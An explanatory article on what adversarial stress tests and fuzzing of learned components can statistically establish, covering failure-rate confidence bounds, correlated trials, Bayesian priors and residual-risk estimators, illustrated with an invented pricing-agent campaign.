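# Adversarial stress tests of learned components: what fuzzing volume, tail estimates and replay can establish

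## What an adversarial stress test is and what its report claims

An adversarial stress test is an automated search for inputs that make a system fail. Programmers have tested ordinary software this way since the early 1990s, and developers now apply the same methods to learned components. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or training by reward rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include a driving policy, a spam classifier, an agent that sets prices, and a language model behind a filter. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines stress testing of autonomous systems as eliciting failures to evaluate robustness.

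After a stress test, someone other than the developer has to judge how much the developer's figures show. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose testing tool helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of testing and no maximum risk that a vulnerability remained undiscovered. Company staff told him that the decision to stop testing was based mostly on experience.

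### The parts of a campaign

A campaign is one complete run of automated stress tests, with its own budget and stopping rule. A trial is one test input or interaction, run from start to scored result, and is called an episode when the component acts over many steps. The harness is the code that generates the inputs, runs the component and records the results.

Testers normally freeze the component during the campaign so that every trial uses the same version. An input generator supplies the trials. For an image classifier, a test input is an image. For an agent that acts step by step, the choice of input is less obvious. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) defines the test case as the initial configuration of the environment, and the testers change nothing after the agent's first action. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning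 Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach. Its configuration for a two-legged walking robot consists of 15 numbers. For a car in the driving simulator CARLA it consists of 66, which set the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which an adversary disturbs the environment throughout the episode. The input is then a sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible inputs multiplies with every step.

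The environment is whatever the component acts on. In a campaign it is usually a simulator, because tests on real roads are slow and can be dangerous. A component may fail in simulation because of a quirk that no real road has, or pass because the simulator lacks something that would have made it fail.

An oracle, which may be a rule, a program or a human judge, then decides whether the trial counts as a failure. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the walking robot fails if it falls within 300 steps, and the car fails if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. No driver could succeed in some of the random configurations, so they count a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completes the same task. Oracles for language models take more work to build. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the stored memory of language-model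 agents by changing either the user's request or the memory, then checking, for example, whether the agent still retrieves a record that the testers have deleted. The search does not use the failure verdicts to choose the next inputs.

A stress test records a failure as a pass when the oracle cannot recognise it. It also misses failures that need inputs the generator cannot produce. Böhme gives the example of a phone app that fails only when the battery is low, tested with a generator that cannot simulate a low battery. Any guarantee from a campaign therefore covers only the failures that the generator can reach and the oracle can detect.

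The last part is the log, which records the input, the component's version, the random choices and the result for each trial. With a good log, an outsider can rerun a recorded failure.

### Three forms of fuzzing

Most campaigns produce their inputs by fuzzing, the automated generation of many unusual inputs. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the word to a 1990 paper by Miller and colleagues about a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. They define fuzzing more broadly, as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the program's expected inputs. A typical fuzzer picks a seed, which is an existing and usually well-formed input, and alters it to make new test cases. It runs those, passes the results to the oracle, in some designs updates its stock of seeds, and repeats the process until the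 budget runs out.

Plain blackbox fuzzing draws or mutates inputs at random, without seeing the program's internals or using feedback from earlier trials. It rarely finds faults that depend on narrow conditions. If a fault appears only when a 32-bit field holds one particular value, a random value triggers it about once in 4.3 billion attempts. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) makes the same point about conditions that random mutation almost never satisfies. But blackbox fuzzing is fast, which helps considerably when testing learned agents. Kang and colleagues gave random testing and five published fuzzers 12 hours each. On the walking robot, random testing ran about 445,000 test cases and found 8,026 distinct crashes, second to MDPFuzz, a fast mutation-based fuzzer that found 11,945. Two fuzzers that train extra neural networks to guide the search ran far fewer cases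 and found about 1,000 crashes each. On the driving task, which has a much larger input space, random testing ranked fourth of six, although several of the counts varied widely between repetitions.

Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps a mutated input for further mutation if it exercises something new, which in ordinary software usually means code that no earlier input had reached. This measure fails for neural networks because, as Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz*, a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications and often executes the same lines of code for very different inputs. They looked instead at activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce, and counted an input as new if its activations were further than a set distance from all those already stored. They tested the method on a digit classifier that they had built with a numerically fragile loss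 function and that had 98% validation accuracy. No image in the dataset caused a numerical error, but their fuzzer quickly found inputs that did.

However, activation coverage is a poor measure of how thorough a campaign was. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result in which 25 random images brought a digit classifier close to 100% on a simpler version, the share of units that have switched on at least once. Newer criteria do little better on language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested a range of them on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and found that error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Using coverage to guide generation raised the yield of adversarial inputs by less than 5%. High neuron coverage of a language model shows some variety in the inputs but very little about hidden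 failures.

Optimising fuzzing scores each trial by how close it came to failure and searches for worse scores. Corso and colleagues give miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles, as a common choice of score. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a learned agent does the searching by picking disturbances in a simulator. It earns reward both for causing a failure and for doing so through likely events, so it learns to look for the most probable route to a failure. The search depends on scores that vary between trials. Lin and colleagues note that every successful episode in a standard pole-balancing task earns the same reward, so the reward cannot be used to identify narrow successes. They start with the tasks a human would call hardest and spread further tests evenly over the input space, which required less than half as much testing as random testing.

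### Four claims

A developer who has run a campaign may make any of four claims about the component:

- An exploit exists.
- Failures are rarer than some rate x on the test distribution.
- Losses rarely exceed some amount y.
- No exploit exists.

An exploit is an input or strategy, available to an opponent, that makes the component fail in the way the oracle is meant to detect. One replayable case proves that an exploit exists, at least in the simulator, because anyone with the log can run the case and watch the component fail. This is true however many trials the search took and whether or not it was fair.

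Testing a finite sample of inputs cannot show that no exploit exists, because the exploit may be among the untested inputs. Böhme, adapting a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, writes that fuzzing can show the presence of vulnerabilities but never their absence. The same limit applies when optimisation guides the search. According to *Part-X*, a paper on search-based test generation, such methods are best-effort and guarantee nothing about the absence of failures once the budget is spent.

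One way to cover every possible input is to test them all. Even if each of the 66 numbers in the CARLA configuration could take only two values, there would be about 74 billion billion configurations, and testing them at ten million trials a day would take some 20 billion years. If the component or the simulator behaves randomly, a single run per input would not be enough. The other way is formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers all inputs at once. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can verify some properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such techniques. A proof also holds only for the mathematical model it describes. Odena and Goodfellow give the example of ReluPlex, a verifier that treats matrix multiplication as exactly linear, although rounding errors make it slightly nonlinear on a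 real computer.

The claims about rates and losses lie between these extremes. Both are statistical and refer to a test distribution, which is the probability that the campaign's generator produces each possible input. Changing the generator changes the rate, even if the component stays the same, so a failure rate is close to meaningless without its test distribution. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the share of test cases that ended in a distinct crash ranged from 1.04% to 5.56% for the same walking robot, depending on the fuzzer.

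### Rates, samples and confidence

The failure probability per trial is the share of trials that would fail if testers could keep drawing from the test distribution forever. If that probability is one in a million, a system that handles a million such trials a day fails once a day on average. Testers can't observe the probability directly, so they estimate it from a finite sample of trials.

Kang and colleagues estimated each agent's failure rate from 1,000 random configurations. The walking robot failed in 16 of them, or 1.6%. Another 1,000 configurations might easily have produced 12 or 21 failures by chance. Their much longer random run gave a rate of 1.81%, under a slightly stricter definition of a crash.

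An upper confidence bound allows for this luck. For 16 failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% bound is about 2.4%. If the true failure rate were that high, a sample of 1,000 would show 16 or fewer failures only 5% of the time, and at any higher rate such a result would be even rarer. The "95%" means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. It does not mean that the component is 95% safe, and any particular bound may be too low. The same method gives a bound above zero when the sample contains no failures.

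The calculation assumes that every trial is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Böhme observes that this holds for blackbox fuzzers that ignore feedback. It does not hold for guided fuzzers, where earlier results determine which inputs come next. Guided fuzzers search most intensively, but their trials are the most difficult to turn into a rate.

### The pricing agent

The following example is invented, figures included. A developer has trained an agent to quote prices and trade with counterparties, and tests it in a simulated market. In each episode one counterparty trades with the agent, and whatever the counterparty gains, the agent loses. The oracle is a single rule: an episode is an exploit if the counterparty gains more than 100 units. After the campaign the developer reports:

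- 10 million fuzzed episodes, grown from 2,000 seed scenarios
- no exploit
- a 99.9th-percentile loss of 12 units
- a largest loss of 61 units
- every episode replayable from logged seeds

The word "seed" has two meanings in that list. A seed scenario is a starting situation that the fuzzer mutates, here into an average of 5,000 episodes. A logged seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, which lets the developer rerun an episode with the same random choices. The percentile means that the agent lost 12 units or less in 99.9% of the episodes. It lost more than that in up to 10,000 episodes, and its largest loss was 61 units, below the 100 that would have counted as an exploit.

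A trading firm is considering whether to buy the agent. The firm would run 1 million episodes a day, matching the volume of the entire campaign in ten days. The counterparties would be real traders, who choose their own moves and keep what they win. The firm needs to know what it can conclude from the developer's figures.

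## What zero failures in n trials can bound

The pricing agent's 10 million episodes without an exploit make high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation gives the cut-off.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run of n trials would happen only 5% of the time:

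(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients.

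For small samples, the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives a slightly lower bound than the rule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%. The rule's constant also depends on the confidence level, and is about 0.7 at 50% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. A developer can therefore make the same record look about four times better by quoting a 50% bound instead of a 95% one.

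In 1934, Clopper and Pearson extended the logic to any number of failures. Their upper bound for k failures is the value of p at which n trials would produce k or fewer failures only 5% of the time. For one failure, the equation is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05. When n is large, the bounds are about 3.0/n for no failures, 4.74/n for one and 6.30/n for two. A single exploit in the developer's 10 million episodes would have raised the bound from 3.0 to 4.7 in 10 million. This is a modest change in the estimated rate, but the exploit would matter a great deal to anyone who could repeat it.

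At a rate of 3 in 10 million, the trading firm's 1 million episodes a day would produce 0.3 exploits a day, or about 110 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the record does not rule this one out. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper bound on expected failures in the next m trials is 3m/n. To lower the bound to one exploit a year, the developer would need about 1.1 billion clean episodes.

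Multiplying a rate by a volume works when one episode is enough to cause the harm. Some harms need several steps, and the risk then depends on how much progress survives a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent that testers try separately on each milestone of a dangerous task. In one example, the task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, that bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than from the starting points the testers prepared, which the test does not check.

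These bounds don't cover traders who search for weaknesses, or losses that the oracle misses. They also depend on how the developer produced, counted and selected the trials.

### Trials that resemble each other

Suppose that if one variant of a seed scenario is exploitable, they all are. The campaign has then tested 2,000 different situations 5,000 times each. The bound is 3/2,000, or 0.0015, which would allow 1,500 exploits a day. This also assumes that the 2,000 scenarios are independent draws. If the developer wrote them all with the same few market conditions in mind, the bound is higher still.

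The effective sample size is probably somewhere between 2,000 and 10 million trials. Survey statisticians calculate it by dividing n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The correlation is 0 if members of a family are no more alike than any other trials, and 1 if they always share the same outcome.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this correction to language-model benchmarks, whose writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is only 29% of the nominal one. The pricing agent's families are 200 times larger, so even a slight correlation has a drastic effect:

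| Correlation within a family | Effective trials | Bound per million episodes, using effective trials | Bound per million episodes, using a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 196,000 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 150 | 26 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The beta-binomial model draws each family's failure probability from a beta distribution and gives the probability of zero failures directly. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. The recommended practice is to report the exact bound on the nominal count alongside a bound from a model of the dependence. Correlation raises the bound under both methods, but their results differ by a factor of four to six in the middle rows of the table, and each is only as reliable as its assumption about how failures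 cluster.

The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, but could check whether ordinary losses vary as much between variants of one scenario as between scenarios. If they do, the variants are probably not just copies of each other. This evidence is indirect, because exploits may cluster even where ordinary losses do not.

Feedback between trials is a more serious problem. In Kaur's framework, an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to repeat the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed. If the pricing agent's fuzzer used earlier results to choose later episodes, the 10 million episodes count as one clean trial. One clean trial gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 95% on the chance that another such campaign would find an exploit.

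Testers can also count the wrong thing. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can use these counts to estimate the share of prompts that can draw such a response (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users would experience.

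Repeating a prompt many times measures how often the model fails on that prompt. Broadwater (2026) does this in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* and treats each response as an independent trial, but concedes that shared server conditions could correlate the responses and make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Similarly, *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons why robot trials may be correlated.

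### Patching, stopping and selective reporting

A bound applies to only one version of the component. Suppose the developer had found an exploit after 6 million episodes, retrained the agent, and then run 4 million clean episodes. Only the last 4 million would count, because the first 6 million tested the old agent. The bound would then be 7.5 in 10 million. Rerunning the old episodes on the new agent would add little if the developer had used them to retrain it.

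Repairs usually help, so results from before a repair may still count for something. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) examined how far such a trend of improvement can be trusted. They fitted eight models to 51 months of data on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from one of Waymo's self-driving cars. After correcting the models for their past bias, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but reject them as evidence about very rare and serious failures, because the latest change may have made the car much worse, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure.

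The stopping rule also affects the chance of a false pass. Suppose the developer wants to show a rate below 3 in 10 million and plans up to three checks. The agent passes if it has no exploits after 10 million episodes, at most one after 15.8 million, or at most two after 21 million, which is when the Clopper-Pearson bound meets the target for each count. An agent whose true rate is exactly 3 in 10 million would pass each check 5% of the time, but the probability that it passes at least one of the three is about 9.4%.

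*CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a method for certifying learned policies, recommends extending a test only while the results so far leave certification feasible. This can save many trials, but the error calculation then has to account for the repeated checks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say it also has to account for any acceptance rule that testers choose after seeing the responses. Sequential tests account for repeated checks by design. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials with the same control of errors.

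Selective reporting can do more damage than either. If the agent's true failure rate is 3 in 10 million, a campaign of 10 million independent episodes has a 5% chance of producing no failures. A developer who runs 14 such campaigns has about an even chance of getting at least one without failures. If the report mentions only that campaign, the buyer will calculate a bound of 3 in 10 million and cannot know about the other 13. The correct bound uses every trial on the final version, including those that failed. Kaur proposes that developers register their sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, which would make it harder to omit a campaign with unfavorable results.

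### How far a clean run should change someone's mind

A confidence bound gives the range of failure rates consistent with the test record. Kaur instead asks how strongly a run with no failures favours one rate over another.

A run of 520 prompts with no harmful output is weak evidence that a language model's rate of harmful output is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, though 520 prompts is the size of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. The run would be clean 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence at all. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 44%.

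The clean run is stronger evidence against the higher rate when harm is more common. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, and the same person should now give the higher rate a probability of only 7%. For rare failures the ratio is roughly e^(−np(1−r)), where p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate as a fraction of it. For a given r, the strength of the evidence therefore depends on np, the number of failures expected at the higher rate.

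Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses on a fixed budget. Seeing no failures in 100,000 independent prompts cannot halve the odds of a given failure rate against half that rate if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that point, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and find another kind of evidence. If the pricing agent's 10 million episodes were independent, the corresponding limit would be about 1.4 in 10 million.

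The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts without a failure when the higher hypothesized failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Critics have argued that safety benchmarks are often too small, that their scores rarely support comparisons between systems, and that a model may refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another. Kaur accepts these criticisms but thinks calling benchmarks worthless is an overcorrection. A laboratory that runs AdvBench on a type of harm with a 1% rate can claim to have shifted the odds by a factor of ten. If the rate is 0.01%, it can claim only an upper bound of 1 in 174, and should publish that figure instead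 of just saying that it saw no harmful output.

The paper also reports that, at a 1% rate, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. A run with only one harmful output is still evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five in 520 prompts.

Kaur's reply to the critics holds only if the trials are approximately independent and numerous enough, the scoring rule stays fixed, the test inputs represent those in deployment, and a pass reflects a general property of the model rather than familiarity with particular wordings. Existing benchmarks may well not represent deployment. On one measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against 9,089 real user queries. A model could fail constantly on inputs that the benchmark almost never contains, so zero failures on the benchmark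 does not bound the failure rate in deployment without some assumption linking the two distributions. Kaur points out that the prompts might still resemble real attacks, but knows of no large public collection of attacks with which to check. The reply therefore establishes that zero failures can be informative about the kinds of prompts in the benchmark, but not about deployment.

### Road testing and prior evidence

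Self-driving cars are the best-known case in which the rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 death rate on US roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

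That is the favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More common events are easier to bound, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to bound the crash rate at the human level. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

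Zhao and colleagues, at Heriot-Watt University and City, University of London, replied that this calculation leaves out everything engineers know before the cars reach the road, which Bayesian statistics can include. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and uses the test results to update it to a posterior. Unlike a classical bound, a Bayesian 95% bound is a value that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below, given the prior and the data.

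When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives almost exactly 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, gives about 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends using all the available information to form the prior. It also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

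Zhao and colleagues doubt that assessors usually know enough to justify a complete prior. An assessor might reasonably be 90% confident that the failure rate is below the target, but a complete prior adds many claims that nobody has defended. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement like this one. Among all the priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claimed bound.

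If there are no failures, this worst case is simple. Call the target rate ε, the assessor's confidence in it θ, and the claimed bound p. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. The number of clean miles needed for 95% posterior confidence is then approximately

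n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues take a target one hundred times safer than human drivers and ask how many clean miles would show that the cars are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the target needs 69 million miles. One who starts with 10% needs 476 million, considerably more than the 275 million in the RAND calculation. The two methods need about the same mileage when the initial confidence is close to 50%.

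The saving at 90% comes almost entirely from the prior, since the driving only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. An assessor who began at 95% would not need to drive at all. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing the learned driving system with a simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. They admit that nobody yet knows how to justify enough prior confidence for the safety levels people want from autonomous cars.

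Under conservative Bayesian inference, even an optimistic assessor cannot use failure-free driving to support a bound below the target rate, because the partial prior contains no information about lower rates. Deaths during testing also increase the mileage required. After 43 deaths, an assessor with 90% initial confidence needs 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion in the classical calculation.

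These mileages are still calculated as if every mile were an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend the method to assessors who doubt this, using a nuclear power plant's protection system as their example. They find that assuming independence can make Bayesian assessments extremely optimistic, because dependent tests may be very likely to show no failures even when the failure rate is too high. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than one with failures, possibly because a long clean run may consist of near-repetitions of the same test, whereas scattered failures suggest that the tests differ. The effect of assuming independence ranges from almost none to too large to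 ignore, depending on the case.

For the pricing agent, prior evidence might come from a hand-written rule that closes a trade before the loss reaches 100 units. Suppose the firm checks this rule and becomes 90% confident that the exploit rate is at most 1 in 100 million. With 10 million independent clean episodes, the conservative method gives a bound of 0.85 in 10 million. If the firm were only 10% confident, the same episodes would give a bound of 5.2 in 10 million, which is looser than the rule of three gives.

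## Estimating what a fuzzer has not yet reached

The rule of three uses only the fact that each trial passed, but passing trials can differ in what happened during them. In some of the pricing agent's episodes, prices collapse while the agent holds a large stock, and in others a counterparty cancels most of its orders. If new kinds of behaviour were still appearing near the end of the campaign, more probably remain, and some may be exploitable. Software-testing researchers have borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how much behaviour remains unseen.

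### Fuzzing as species sampling

Ecologists who survey a rainforest cannot catch every insect, so they estimate what they missed from how often they saw the species they did catch. Böhme cites a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 arthropods of 6,144 species from less than half a hectare. In his framework, a test input corresponds to an animal, and the program's behaviour on that input corresponds to the animal's species. A species can be a line of code, a branch, a crash or any other discrete property of the program's behaviour, and one input can belong to many species.

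The framework involves three quantities:

- The residual risk is the probability that the next trial triggers a failure the campaign has not yet found.
- The discovery probability is the probability that the next trial shows at least one new kind of behaviour.
- The coverage rate is the expected number of new kinds in the next trial.

They always stand in the same order:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

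The first inequality holds because a failure counts as its own kind of behaviour, so a trial with a new failure always shows a new kind. The second holds because one trial may show many new kinds at once. For example, if one trial in 1,000 reaches new code, and each such trial reaches 50 new lines, the discovery probability is 0.001 and the coverage rate is 0.05 new lines per trial.

The Good-Turing estimator, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, estimates the coverage rate from singletons, the kinds of behaviour that appeared in exactly one trial. Take n recorded trials and set one aside. The kinds that this trial shows and the other n − 1 do not are precisely its singletons. Repeating this for every trial gives a total of f₁, the number of singletons in the whole record. On average, then, a trial would have shown f₁/n new kinds if it had come last:

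coverage rate ≈ f₁/n

The estimate tends to be very slightly high, because it describes the situation after n − 1 trials instead of n. It assumes that the trials are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but assumes nothing about how many kinds exist or how rare they are.

Suppose the developer sorted the pricing agent's 10 million episodes into kinds of behaviour and found 40 kinds that appeared exactly once. The estimate would be 40/10,000,000, or 4 in a million. If the trading firm's counterparties behaved like the fuzzer, the firm should expect about four new kinds of behaviour on its first day.

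The Good-Turing figure is a looser limit on exploits than the rule of three, which gave 0.3 in a million for the same campaign. This holds for any clean campaign with more than three singletons. The Good-Turing figure is also only a point estimate, with no allowance for luck. It is useful because it estimates how much of the generator's range the campaign has yet to produce. A clean campaign of the same length with 40,000 singletons would have the same rule-of-three bound, but the developer could hardly claim to have explored the agent's behaviour.

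In 1992 the computer scientist John Rushby objected to any extrapolation from tested to untested software. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behaviour is continuous, but a program may treat two neighbouring inputs completely differently. Böhme replies that these estimators do not rely on neighbouring inputs behaving alike. He accepts that someone can write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches, but says that typical programs do not have one. That may be fair for accidental bugs, but it is less convincing for exploits, because an opponent may look for exactly the branch that random inputs almost never reach.

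### Counting trials instead of code elements

Good-Turing estimates are often far too high when the kinds of behaviour being counted are code elements, because the first run of a function covers many of its lines at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary program that has a common half and a rare half. A run covers 20 to 30 code elements in the common half or about 1,000 in the rare half. After 99 runs there are four singletons, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run is the first to enter the rare half, and it raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, which is useless as an upper bound because a probability cannot exceed 1.

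Their estimator instead counts the trials that contain at least one singleton and divides by n. After the 100th run there are three such trials, so the estimate is 0.03. Each trial counts only once, however many singletons it contains, so the result estimates the discovery probability directly and cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme took the formula from Ma and Chao, who developed it with Chinese quatrains in mind because several rare characters may occur together in one line. If the pricing agent's 40 singletons all came from 10 episodes, the estimated discovery probability would fall from 4 in a million to 1 in a million.

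Lee and Böhme tested both estimators on eight open-source programs from FuzzBench, a widely used fuzzing benchmark. Six of the programs had already run on a billion generated inputs without crashing. They used a fuzzer that ignored feedback and ran each 24-hour campaign 20 times. To check an estimate, they ran the same number of trials again and counted how many reached code that the original trials had not. In one campaign on the font library FreeType, the first 24 hours produced 425 singletons, spread over 59 trials. In the second set of trials, 58 reached new code.

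For the median program, the new estimator's error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The gain was largest where code elements clustered strongly. The error was 98% lower on the database SQLite, but only 5% lower on the image library libpng. A tester who wanted to fuzz SQLite until the discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 could have stopped after 6.4 minutes on average. Using the new estimator, the tester would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, and using Good-Turing, after nearly six hours.

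Overstating the risk in this way wastes time but is safe. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of reaching new code would overstate the risk of a bug, since most new code is harmless. On four programs in which the fuzzer found bugs, the new estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the measured chance of finding another bug, and the Good-Turing estimate was roughly 125 to 3,600 times that chance.

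### Guided fuzzers and adaptive bias

With coverage-guided fuzzers, the estimate can understate the current chance of a new discovery, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose a program checks a file's header before reading the rest, and random inputs almost never pass the check. Once an input does pass, a guided fuzzer saves it and mutates it further, so many later inputs also pass and begin to reach the code behind the check. The earlier trials had almost no chance of reaching that code, but they still count in the denominator n, which makes the estimate too low.

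Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the risk that remains in guided campaigns. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls to her limit might have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far.

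The available corrections are still crude. Lee and Böhme tried several on guided campaigns against the same eight programs. One correction counts only singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved a new input, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program. Another makes a separate estimate for each saved input and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that input. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, and counting trials instead of code elements reduced this to about 30. A tester choosing between them should prefer the overestimate, but neither is accurate enough to use as a measured failure rate.

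In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues tried to remove the bias by dividing a guided campaign into stretches in which the mix of inputs changed little. They shuffled the trials in each stretch, treated the result as an unguided campaign, and extrapolated the trend in the estimates. On four of five programs, their forecasts of the coverage rate had at most a tenth of the error of a standard method that ignores the bias.

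Statisticians can also estimate how many kinds remain undiscovered. A common formula is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. If the pricing agent had 40 kinds seen once and 20 seen twice, the estimate would be about 40 undiscovered kinds. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that such estimates have tended to be too low in evaluations on programs. One proposed remedy is to wait until f₁ falls to the level of f₂, on the theory that feedback makes little difference by then. This is still a hypothesis, because their paper is a registered report, a research plan published before the results. They plan to test the remedy by comparing guided with random fuzzers and by generating artificial programs whose reachable code is known.

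### Choosing classes for a neural network

All these measurements use code elements as the kinds of behaviour. A neural network executes nearly the same code for every input, so the estimators are badly misleading when applied to its code. The pricing agent might run every line of its network in the first episode. After the second episode no line would be a singleton, and the Good-Turing estimate would be zero with 9,999,998 episodes still to go. Lee and Böhme avoid zero estimates by setting the singleton count to one, but the estimate would then be 1/n, which depends only on the length of the campaign.

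Testers therefore have to choose their own classes of behaviour. One option is neuron coverage, but a few random images can nearly exhaust its simplest version, which soon leaves no singletons, whether or not failures remain. Odena and Goodfellow's distance between activations takes longer to exhaust. Their results are evidence that it can guide a search, but not that the number of singletons predicts the number of undiscovered failures.

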